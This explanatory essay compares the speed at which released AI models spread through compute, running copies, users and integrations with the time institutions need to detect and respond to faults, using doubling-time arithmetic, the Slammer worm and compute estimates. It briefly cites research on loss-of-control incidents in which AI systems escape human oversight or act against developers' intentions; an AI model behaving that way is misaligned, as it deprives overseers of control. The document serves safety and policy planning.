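# How fast a released AI model spreads, and how fast institutions can respond

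## What is a model's footprint, and how can its growth be compared with a reaction time?

The footprint of an AI model is the extent of its deployment: the computing power that serves it, the copies that are running, the people who use it and the other software it can act through. A finished model is a large file of numbers, and before release it may have almost no footprint outside its developer's offices. After release, the footprint can grow within days or months. If the model has a fault, or people find a harmful use for it, someone has to notice, trace the cause, choose a remedy and put it into effect. The reaction time is the time from the start of the problem until the remedy works. By then, a fault that began among a few thousand users may affect a few million, depending on both the reaction time and how fast the footprint grows. Epidemiologists and network engineers have studied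 how spread compares with response in outbreaks of disease and malicious software, and most of the arithmetic also applies to AI models.

### The four parts of a footprint

Serving capacity, which the industry also calls inference capacity, is the computing power available to run a finished model for its users. Because chips differ in power, it helps to measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. An instance is one running copy of the model working on one task or conversation. Users are the people who interact with the model. An integration is a connection that lets the model act through other software, data or accounts, such as a company's email.

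These four grow at different speeds because different things hold them back. Capacity needs chips, electricity and testing, and tends to arrive in steps. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes how engineers bring a model into service, starting with a few chips. They send short scripted requests and check the replies, then run agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The deployment grows to its target size only when quality holds up. A weekly count of chips would show a small plateau and then a jump, so a doubling time fitted through the jump would mean little.

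An operator can start and stop instances in seconds, within the available capacity. People take longer to adopt a product because they have to hear of it and decide to try it. Integrations grow unevenly, since one software vendor can connect all its customers with a single update while a cautious bank spends months reviewing one connection.

User numbers are also a poor guide to how much work a model does. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) modelled an institution with 20,000 students and estimated how many times software calls a model for each message a person types. The ratio rises from 1.13 to 1.38 to 2.17 across three scenarios, so model calls could nearly double even if people sent no more messages. In the last scenario, which assumes heavy integration in 2030, ordinary chat uses about 2% of the electricity, while the extra text that tools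 and workflows feed to the model accounts for about 43%. These figures are modelled, but the direction is plausible.

The right count to use in a calculation depends on the type of harm. Harm from bad medical advice grows roughly with the number of users. Damage from an agent that breaks into computers grows with the number of instances, and damage from a leak of connected data grows with the number of integrations.

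### What a reaction time contains

Reaction time has five stages. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, attribution is tracing it to its cause, decision is choosing what to do, and action is doing it. The last stage, reach, is the time the change needs to get to everyone or everything it should protect.

Identifying a food poisoning outbreak can take more than three weeks. In a sample calendar from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), *Foodborne Outbreak Investigation Timeline*, someone eats contaminated food on day 1, feels ill on day 3 and sees a doctor on day 5. On day 9 a laboratory identifies the germ, which completes detection for this one patient. Attribution takes longer. Sending the sample to a public health laboratory may take a week, and sequencing takes another 2 to 10 days. On day 23 CDC scientists match the germ's genetic fingerprint to other recent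 cases and identify an outbreak, but they may still have to find the food. The next stage is the decision whether to warn the public, in which CDC and its partners consider how serious the outbreak is, whether it is growing and how specific a warning they can give. The action is a notice or a recall, and reach ends when the last shopper has thrown the food away.

Other researchers divide the interval differently. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues divided it into detecting the threat, alerting all defenders, and activating the defence. They left out a decision stage because they had automatic systems in mind. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report on AI systems that escape human oversight, divides it into detection, escalation and containment. The report found no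 clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response.

The decision is worth treating as a separate stage because it often takes much of the time. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, describes security teams whose software continuously raises alerts and carries out scripted responses, while human analysts still judge which alerts are real and which remedy fits. Intruders take 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine to a second, and the fastest took 27 seconds. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), there are no clear processes for detecting, attributing or remedying AI incidents such as model theft or a model acting against its developer's intentions. The stages can also overlap, since a company can switch off a feature before anyone knows what went wrong.

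A reaction time also needs a starting point, and some harms have none. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight criteria for escalating an incident on ten cases. The criteria worked reliably for severe events with a clear onset and an identifiable role for AI, but were harder to apply to harms that accumulate. At the peak of one episode, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A reviewer might rate any single image as moderate, and only all of them together as severe. For harms that continue, Gomez and colleagues borrow a method from banks, which track fraud losses against a tolerance and react to an abnormal change in the rate. The reaction time can be measured from that change.

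### The arithmetic of growth and delay

Suppose a footprint doubles at a steady pace. Its size when the response takes effect is

N(R) = N₀ × 2^(R/T)

N₀ is the footprint when the problem starts, measured in whichever unit suits the harm. T is the doubling time, or how long the footprint takes to double at its current rate. R is the reaction time in the same unit as T, so R/T is the number of doublings that fit into the reaction time. Two counts are enough to estimate T. If a footprint grows from q₁ to q₂ in t days, it has doubled log₂(q₂/q₁) times, so T = t / log₂(q₂/q₁).

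The size at the end leaves out how long people were exposed along the way. Adding up the footprint over every moment from 0 to R gives the cumulative exposure:

E = N₀ × (T / ln 2) × (2^(R/T) − 1)

If N₀ is the number of users and time is measured in days, E is in user-days. One user-day is one person using the model for one day. The constant ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, and comes from integrating the growth curve.

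Often the useful question runs the other way: how much time is there before the footprint passes some limit X? The response must take effect within

R = T × log₂(X/N₀)

Suppose a model has 100,000 users and the number doubles every 16 days. If the company responsible for it takes 3 days to react, the model will have about 114,000 users by then and will have accumulated about 320,000 user-days of exposure. If the company takes 85 days, the model will have about 4 million users and 89 million user-days, half of them from the last 16 days. The delay is 28 times as long, but the exposure is about 280 times as large. The company has 53 days to act before the model reaches 1 million users. Raising that limit to 2 million adds only one doubling time, 16 days.

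In this model, a day of delay at any stage before the response takes effect increases the final footprint by the same factor. A ten-day delay in either detection or decision-making multiplies the footprint by 1.54.

Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every 3 days before governments intervened, and that distancing measures took at least 9 days to show in the figures. The ratio R/T was therefore at least about 3, which means cases could grow about eightfold or more before a measure's effect was visible. In the UK, daily confirmed cases did rise roughly eightfold in the 9 days after the government asked people with symptoms to stay at home on 13 March 2020. Pellis and colleagues argue that doubling time and delay matter more for the timing of a response than the better-known reproduction number,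 the average number of people each case infects, because that number doesn't measure speed.

Exponential growth need not be fast, as *Microbial Primer* points out, but its size is easy to miss until late. If an empty Olympic pool starts with one drop of water and the number of drops doubles every ten seconds, the pool is about 1.5% full after five minutes and overflows in six.

People judge exponential growth badly, and how badly depends on how the question is worded. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, told 459 students in Switzerland about a country with 974 infections, growing by 26% a day. The median guess for the total after 30 days was 15,000, when the correct answer was about a million. When the same growth was described as a doubling every 3 days, the guess rose to 256,000, still far too low. When students were asked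 how long the country had until it reached a million cases, the median answer was right. These results are a good reason to prefer doubling times to growth rates, and to express a result as days remaining before a limit.

### Ceilings and installed bases

No footprint doubles for ever. Chips run out, or everyone who wants the product has it. The usual description of growth toward a ceiling is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

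N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

K is the ceiling, t is the time since the start, and T is now the doubling time in the early phase, far below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 5 million, the invented model has 2.2 million users after 85 days instead of 4 million. The ceiling makes no visible difference after 3 days, and it delays the millionth user by less than five days. A defender whose limit is well below the ceiling therefore gains little time from it.

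A model's footprint is often large on the first day, without any growth. A developer can put a new model behind a popular product, and the people who already use the product get the new model the next time they open it. These people, together with the software already connected, are the installed base. Exposure is then N₀ × R, the initial number of users multiplied by the reaction time.

| Invented case | Users after 3 days | Users after 85 days | User-days in 3 days | User-days in 85 days |
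|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 users, doubling every 16 days | 114,000 | 4.0 million | 320,000 | 89 million |
| The same, with a ceiling of 5 million | 114,000 | 2.2 million | 320,000 | 66 million |
| New model behind a base of 100 million | 100 million | 100 million | 300 million | 8.5 billion |

The installed base of 100 million users passes 89 million user-days within its first day. Halving an 85-day reaction time cuts the growing product's exposure by a factor of seven, but only halves the exposure of an installed base.

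When a model has a large user base, even a rare problem also affects many people. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation.

A developer can restore gradual growth, and in effect choose T, with a staged release, which opens a model to successively larger groups. If 1 million of the 100 million users get the model on the first day and the group doubles every 3 days, the first 3 days produce about 4.3 million user-days instead of 300 million.

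These calculations do not by themselves show that anyone is in danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses a similar mismatch as τ_AI < τ_response, meaning that the interval between consequential changes in deployed AI is shorter than the time needed to assess them and respond. According to the paper, this inequality does not prove existing safeguards inadequate, because restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and a developer may delay deployment until further controls exist. R/T has the same limitation, because a harmless model's footprint can double every week without requiring any reaction, and the danger from a harmful model depends on how much damage each user-day does.

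Logistic curves have also been used to model regulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts capabilities that improve from month to month with major legislation that takes years, and Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, tried to quantify that gap. Kim drew one S-curve for the technology and a later one for regulation, based on the dates of the EU's AI Act, and measured the area between them. In this model, starting regulation a year earlier shrank the area by 64.2%, and cutting its roll-out from two years to one shrank it by 30.3%.

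Those percentages deserve little weight. Kim places the midpoint of the regulation curve at the starting lag plus half the roll-out time, so cutting a year from the lag moves the curve by twelve months, while cutting a year from the roll-out moves it by only six. The roughly twofold advantage of an early start comes mostly from this assumption. The technology curve also uses the doubling time of the computing power used to train models, which doesn't measure how much the models are used. Kim says the figures illustrate a mechanism and are not precise predictions. The mechanism is still useful. When a response reaches people gradually, it protects some of them during the roll-out, so saving a day before the roll-out begins helps more than saving a day within it.

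### A measured case: computer worms

Worms are programs that copy themselves between computers over a network, without anyone opening a file. The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all.

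Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes at 8.5 seconds each. The measurements fit this fairly well. The worm reached its full scanning rate of over 55 million probes a second after about three minutes, then slowed because its own traffic had clogged the networks. Defenders would have had to react within about 80 seconds to hold it to 1% of those machines.

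Defenders responded quickly by human standards, but much more slowly than the worm spread. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that many sites were filtering out the worm's traffic within an hour. The filters relieved the congested networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. An hour holds more than 400 of Slammer's doublings, so the growth formula without a ceiling gives an absurdly large number of machines. A researcher had discovered the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a fix before the flaw became public. Detection, attribution, decision and action were therefore complete before the worm existed, but the response failed at the reach stage because the fix was not in place on the machines that the worm infected.

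*Internet Quarantine* had examined more generally how fast a defence must react. Moore and colleagues simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines and a worm like Code Red, an earlier and slower outbreak, with each infected machine probing ten random internet addresses a second. They considered a defence completely effective if, with 95% certainty, at most 1% of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours. To meet that standard, blacklisting, which blocks traffic from each machine known to carry the worm, had to react within 20 minutes. Content filtering, which blocks any traffic that matches the worm's signature, had 2 hours because a single alert covers every copy of the worm.

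The formulas come close to both results. There are about 4.3 billion addresses, so an infected machine sending ten probes a second finds a vulnerable one about once every 20 minutes. A blacklist therefore has to act within 20 minutes, before the average infected machine has passed the worm on. At that rate, the number of infected machines doubles every 13.8 minutes. Starting from one machine, the worm needs 11.8 doublings to reach 1% of the vulnerable machines, which takes about 2.7 hours, compared with 2 hours in the simulation. The simulation gives a shorter limit because it includes outbreaks in which the worm happens to find its first victims early.

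For worms that probe 10 and 100 times as fast, the limit formula gives reaction times of 21 minutes and 2.1 minutes to stay below 10%. Moore and colleagues report 18 minutes and 2 minutes for content filtering. But the formula's answer is proportional to T, and the real Code Red had a doubling time of about 37 minutes, which would raise the 2.7 hours to more than 7.

A fast reaction was not enough when the defence had gaps. Filtering traffic at the 100 best-connected internet providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks with vulnerable machines. A worm sending 100 probes a second still reached at least 18% of the vulnerable machines through the remaining paths, even when the defence reacted in under a second.

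The analogy with AI models is limited because they spread differently. Every machine that Slammer infected immediately began infecting others, without human action. Commercial models spread only when people act, such as when a person signs up, a company signs a contract or an operator adds chips. Word of mouth can make adoption look exponential for a while, but a price change or a shortage of capacity can suddenly alter the doubling time. A value of 2^(R/T) calculated from one period may therefore be a poor estimate for the next. Slammer also harmed every machine it infected, whereas most people who use a flawed model come to no harm. Estimating the harm from a model therefore requires multiplying exposure by a rate of harm that is often unknown.

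Control also differs, mostly in the defender's favour. Nobody could switch Slammer off from one place, but a developer that runs a model on servers it controls can limit it, withdraw it or restore an earlier version for every user at once. The response may therefore reach users very soon after the decision. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are closer to the worm in this respect. They do not copy themselves, but the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, and whoever holds the old file chooses whether to install it, as the owners of those database servers chose whether to install the patch in the months before Slammer.

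## How fast can the computing capacity behind a model grow?

The doubling time for serving capacity depends mostly on where the additional chips come from. A developer can shift chips from its other work in hours or days, rent a finished data centre in weeks, or build one in months. New power supplies and large chip orders take years.

A large model doesn't fit on a single chip, so an operator loads its parameters into the memory of a group of chips. Software spreads incoming requests across many such groups, and each group works on many requests at once. The chips read a request and then produce the reply one token (a small piece of text, often part of a word) at a time. When every group is full, new requests have to wait or the operator turns them away. To add capacity, the operator loads the same parameters onto more chips.

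### Shifting chips the developer already has

Loading the model is quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. A connection that carries 10 gigabytes a second delivers it in 100 seconds, and one that carries 1 gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes. The operator then starts and tests the serving software, which may take longer than the loading. If the chips were busy, the operator first has to save the progress of any training run and either let conversations with an older model finish or move them elsewhere.

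A company has a limited number of chips it can shift from research to serving its products. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a data set from the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving its products and research, which includes training. OpenAI could therefore have at most roughly doubled its serving capacity by stopping all research and training.

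Developers inside larger companies have more computing capacity to draw on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, of which its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million. Most of the rest supported Google's cloud business and systems such as content recommendation, so Google could not have moved them to DeepMind without letting down customers or weakening its own products.

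Chips are also becoming more specialised. In the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described a new generation of Google's AI chips with one design for training and another for serving. A developer can probably still serve a model on training chips, but each reply would cost more.

These limits apply to a company's total capacity, but the capacity serving a single new model can grow much faster. If the model starts on 1% of the serving chips and then replaces an older model on all the others, its capacity grows a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, without the company adding any chips. Developers usually disclose figures for the whole company, which are a poor guide to how fast a replacement model's capacity grows in its first weeks.

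### Renting a finished data centre

In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran short of chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference on 6 May that the company had planned for 10-fold annual growth, but revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. He said this had caused "difficulties with compute", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*.

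The 80-fold figure is annualised, meaning that it is what one quarter's growth would amount to if it continued for a year. Epoch AI traces it to a tripling in three months, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The two growth rates correspond to these doubling times:

Actual: T = 12 / log₂(80) = 12 / 6.32 = 1.9 months

Planned: T = 12 / log₂(10) = 12 / 3.32 = 3.6 months

Under Anthropic's plan, usage would have grown to 1.8 times its starting level after one quarter. It grew to about 3 times that level, which is about 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for. That gap is much smaller than the figures of 80 and 10 suggest, but a company whose chips are nearly all busy cannot serve that much extra usage.

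Anthropic rationed access by capping how much subscribers could use Claude Code, its programming tool, in any five-hour period. Some subscribers had a lower cap at busy times. Anthropic also limited how fast other companies' software could call its models. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* describes the caps as aggressive and mentions a shift toward charging by usage.

On the day of Amodei's talk, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic said that "within the month" it would have more than 300 megawatts of capacity, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which implies that some of its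 GPUs are more powerful than an H100.

The schedule was probably a little slower than the announcement suggests. In its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public, SpaceX describes capacity as "ramping in May and June 2026 at a reduced fee" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The companies signed on 3 May, according to *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*. If SpaceX kept to its schedule, full capacity arrived within about two months of signing.

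This speed was possible because the building, electricity and chips were already in place, and SpaceX could spare them. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Musk as saying SpaceX had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, told Axios that Colossus 1 had capacity "that Grok's user base never grew into". Axios also cites a report that SpaceX was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though weak demand may explain only part of the low figure.

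Another developer in a hurry might not find such a site. In principle it could rent from a large pool, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But by May 2026 the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% that year, which suggests that little of the pool was idle.

Colossus 1 gave Anthropic enough capacity for only a few weeks of growth at the pace of early 2026, a doubling every 1.9 months. Its 300,000 H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the 1.19 million that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. An increase of a quarter is 0.32 of a doubling, which takes about 19 days at that pace. The lease raised serving capacity by a larger proportion, because Anthropic had used most of its older capacity for research and training. If half of the older chips and all of Colossus 1 served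 customers, serving capacity rose by half, enough for about five weeks of growth. Anthropic had also added other chips since December, so both estimates are too high.

Rented capacity can also disappear quickly. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at almost $45 billion. The agreements also cover some capacity at Colossus 2. Either company can end them with 90 days' notice, and Musk later described the arrangement as a 180-day lease with rolling cancellation rights. A model whose growth depends on such a lease could lose that capacity within a few months, for reasons unrelated to its users.

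### Building a data centre

The Colossus sites were also built unusually fast. *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* reports that the first came online in 122 days, because the builders reused an existing factory shell, and the second in 91 days. It gives the industry benchmark for a 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site as about two years. The Colossus times come from a document for investors, and "online" need not mean that every chip was running. They are best read as the fastest a determined builder has managed, with much of the usual work already done or skipped.

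Once a building is finished, it still takes time to get the chips in it working. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that it took about three months from the delivery of its hardware to the first income from it. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave had cut this to "within weeks" by late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's chips are first used roughly six weeks to six months after Nvidia sells them.

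Even the record times are long compared with Anthropic's growth in early 2026. With usage doubling every 1.9 months, demand would have tripled in the 91 days that Colossus 2 took and more than quadrupled in the 122 days that Colossus 1 took. It makes no sense to extrapolate that rate over the two years of an ordinary project. If usage instead doubled every 5.5 months, a developer that breaks ground today would have to plan for about 21 times today's traffic.

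### Securing power and chips

Developers have to order capacity far ahead, as Anthropic's larger contracts show. When it announced the Colossus 1 lease, Anthropic also listed an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026. Another 5 gigawatts, from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, would begin to come online in 2027. According to an OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025, so the two agreements could multiply its capacity by about eight, or three doublings. At the pace of early 2026, demand would grow that much within six months, but the new capacity arrives over several years.

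A developer could avoid shortages by ordering far more chips than it expects to need, but it would have to pay for them even if the customers never came. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its cloud commitments remain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031, though some of that may not be for AI. At the time of the Colossus 1 lease, Musk's company had built more capacity than its own product needed, and Anthropic had ordered too little.

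The largest developers have so far increased their computing capacity faster than the world's supply of chips has grown, by taking a rising share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 (a doubling time of 7.6 months), while OpenAI's quadrupled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's stock and continue to quadruple their compute each year while that stock triples, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than chip production. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level that was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

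Some slowing may come sooner. OpenAI's power capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts in the two years to the end of 2025, doubling every 7.4 months. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, the doubling time would lengthen to 9 months.

### How fast capacity has grown

Among the leading developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, and only as electrical power. Epoch AI converts this power into H100-equivalents by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix of types Nvidia sold, after a delay for installation. It weights each chip by its rated number of 8-bit calculations per second. For Anthropic, it starts from a rival's estimate, in the OpenAI memo, and allows a larger margin of error. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's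 hardware the AI laboratory can use.

These are the estimates for the end of 2025, with intervals that Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true value:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
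| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The totals include research and training as well as serving. OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models to its own customers, which could increase the total by up to about 25%. OpenAI may have no operational control over those chips, so the capacity behind a model can be larger than the capacity its developer manages.

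Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. Over the two years to the end of 2025, that gives

T = 24 / log₂(1,743,000 / 103,000) = 24 / 4.08 = 5.9 months

Using the ends of the 2025 interval instead of the median gives a doubling time of 5.4 to 6.7 months. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud spending. The two methods nearly agree for 2025, but the spending method gives a higher figure for 2024 (506,000), which implies a doubling time of about 7 months during 2025. The uncertainty is therefore about a month either way, which is small enough for most comparisons with institutions' reaction times.

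Anthropic's growth is harder to estimate. Its estimated capacity rose from 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later, a doubling time of 4.8 months. But the first figure is based on spending and the second on power, and the two kinds of evidence conflict. Anthropic's reported cloud bill grew only 2.7-fold, from $2.5 billion in 2024 to $6.8 billion in 2025. This may be partly because much of the new capacity arrived late in 2025 and so added little to that year's bill.

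Serving capacity may have grown faster than these totals. OpenAI used a larger share of its compute for research and training in 2024 than in 2025. If a third of its chips served customers at the end of 2024 and half did a year later, its serving capacity doubled every 4.3 months during 2025, compared with 5.5 months for its total compute.

Google publishes a measure of work done instead of hardware. Its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, processed 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025. Alphabet reported nearly 32 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The doubling time is

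T = 12 / log₂(32 / 7) = 12 / 2.19 = 5.5 months

The figures in between were about 10, 16 and 22 billion, so growth was fairly steady, with a doubling time of 4.4 to 6.5 months in each quarter. Traffic would probably have been higher if Google had had more chips, since Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that the company was still "supply constrained".

| Measure | Growth | Doubling time |
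|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's power capacity, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 9.5-fold in 24 months | 7.4 months |
| OpenAI's compute, same period | 17-fold in 24 months | 5.9 months |
| Anthropic's compute, end of 2024 to end of 2025 | 5.7-fold in 12 months | 4.8 months |
| Google's API traffic, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 4.6-fold in 12 months | 5.5 months |
| Anthropic's revenue and usage, first quarter of 2026 | 3-fold in 3 months | 1.9 months |
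| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 1.45-fold in 3 months | 5.6 months |

Anthropic's early growth rate did not last. Growing 80-fold in a year would have taken its annualised revenue from $9 billion in late 2025 to $720 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, revenue was growing by 45% in three months. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to stronger competing models and also mentions claims about seasonal demand. A large developer can therefore have a two-month doubling time for a quarter, but projecting that rate much further would be a mistake. A doubling time of about six months is better supported for a company's capacity over a year or more.

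### Cheaper replies and longer ones

The same chips can do more work as engineers improve the software and the models. Pichai said in the first quarter of 2026 that Google had cut the cost of its main AI responses in Search by more than 30% since moving them to Gemini 3. The same spending can therefore buy about 1.4 times as many responses. In the next quarter, Pichai reported that the cost of a response in AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, was at its lowest since launch, even though the feature had become more capable.

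These savings multiply the growth in hardware. If hardware doubles every T₁ months and the number of replies per unit of hardware doubles every T₂ months, the number of replies doubles every T months, where

1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂

Suppose a developer doubles its hardware every 6 months and halves the computing needed for each reply every year. The number of replies it can serve then doubles every 4 months. Counting only chips would miss one of the three doublings each year.

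Some efficiency gains are already included in the hardware figures, so they are easy to count twice. OpenAI's compute in H100-equivalents grew faster than its power capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. Google's new serving chip offers 80% better performance per dollar than its predecessor, and a count of H100-equivalents would include some of that gain, but not savings from software and model design.

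Replies have also become longer, which reduces the number of requests a given amount of compute can serve. Reasoning models produce a large amount of intermediate text before they answer. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cites an analysis in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. OpenAI's compute also grew about 17-fold in two years. If its tokens per request rose by the same factor and compute per token stayed constant, OpenAI could serve no more requests than before.

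Token counts therefore overstate how fast people take up a model. If the average request to Google's API used twice as many tokens in 2026 as in 2025, the number of requests grew only 2.3-fold, doubling every 10 months, while the number of tokens doubled every 5.5 months. Google has not published the number of requests. The number of people using its Gemini app rose by only about 54% over the same year.

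The API figures also leave out most of Google's token use. Seven billion tokens a minute is about 300 trillion a month, less than a quarter of the 1.3 quadrillion that Google reported for all its products and interfaces in late 2025. That total grew unevenly, more than doubling between two announcements in May and June 2025 and then rising by only a third by the autumn. The Decoder suspects that the growth came mainly from the introduction of reasoning models. Tokens may still be a better measure than users for harms from agents.

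### Scarce capacity as a brake

When demand grows faster than capacity, a developer eventually runs out of chips, and from then on usage can grow only as fast as capacity does. If D₀ is the initial demand, C₀ the initial capacity, and T_D and T_C their doubling times, the chips run out after

t = log₂(C₀/D₀) / (1/T_D − 1/T_C)

If a developer has twice the computing capacity it needs, but demand doubles every 2 months and capacity every 6, demand would catch up with capacity after 3 months. Six months after that, demand would have grown another eightfold while capacity had only doubled, so the developer could meet a quarter of demand. If institutions took 85 days to react, usage would grow 2.6-fold in that time if it kept up with demand, but only 1.4-fold if it were limited by capacity.

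Usage figures from a period of rationing understate demand. Anthropic was limiting how much customers could use for at least part of the time that usage grew at an 80-fold rate, so demand probably grew even faster.

Usage limits mostly restrain heavy users. A cap on five hours of programming work has little effect on someone who asks a few questions a day, and it does not stop new subscribers from joining. A developer may also reserve its better models for paying customers. Rijo reports that Google limited free users of the Gemini app to its smallest model in October 2026, without giving a reason. Such rules can keep the number of running instances down while the number of users continues to rise. They therefore do less to limit harms from brief conversations than harms from agents that run for hours.

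Usage limits caused by a shortage of computing capacity can also be raised in a day. When it announced the Colossus 1 lease, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for its paid Claude Code plans, removed the reduction at busy times for individual subscribers and raised the API limits for its Opus models. The changes took effect immediately, although the new data centre was due to take weeks to reach full capacity. Amodei presented the deal as a way to raise these limits, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). The timing depended on the supply of chips, and a shortage that happens to slow the spread of a faulty model may end before anyone has found the fault.

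A compute shortage at the developer does not limit the use of an open-weight model, because other people run it on their own or rented chips. At the end of 2025, more than half of the world's AI compute was outside the five leading developers, and Epoch AI lists serving open-weight models among the likely uses of that compute.

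## How many copies of a model can run at once?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably had enough serving capacity to run several million copies of its main model at once. The true number could be ten times lower or higher, partly because a copy has no standard size.

### Why a copy has no natural size

Running a model doesn't use up its parameters, so one file can serve as many conversations as the operator's chips allow. Only the text is specific to each conversation, and the chips hold it in memory in a processed form called the KV cache.

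Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. At each step, the rack reads about 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory, which takes 0.87 milliseconds, and adds one token to every conversation it is working on. Each extra conversation adds only about 0.0005 milliseconds, the time needed to read its own cache. The rack's total output therefore rises as the operator adds conversations, up to about 870, where the chips reach their maximum computing speed. After that, each new conversation slows the others. If conversations start with 25,000 tokens of text instead of 8,000, the rack reaches that limit at about 130 conversations.

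The rack holds one copy of the parameters but runs hundreds of instances, and the operator can run more of them by running each more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that, after ordinary inefficiencies, the rack produces 400,000 tokens a second. That is enough to give 870 users about 460 tokens a second each, or 11,400 users 35 each, which is roughly the slowest speed users accept.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded sessions of programming agents and raises the number of simultaneous agents until replies become slower than a fixed target. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 chip supports 57.5 agents at 30 tokens a second, while an older H200 supports 1.4. NVIDIA tuned the newer system itself and Artificial Analysis set up the older one, so the real gap may be smaller than 41-fold. It is still much larger than the difference in the chips'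 rated speeds, so a count of H100-equivalents is a rough guide to the number of agents.

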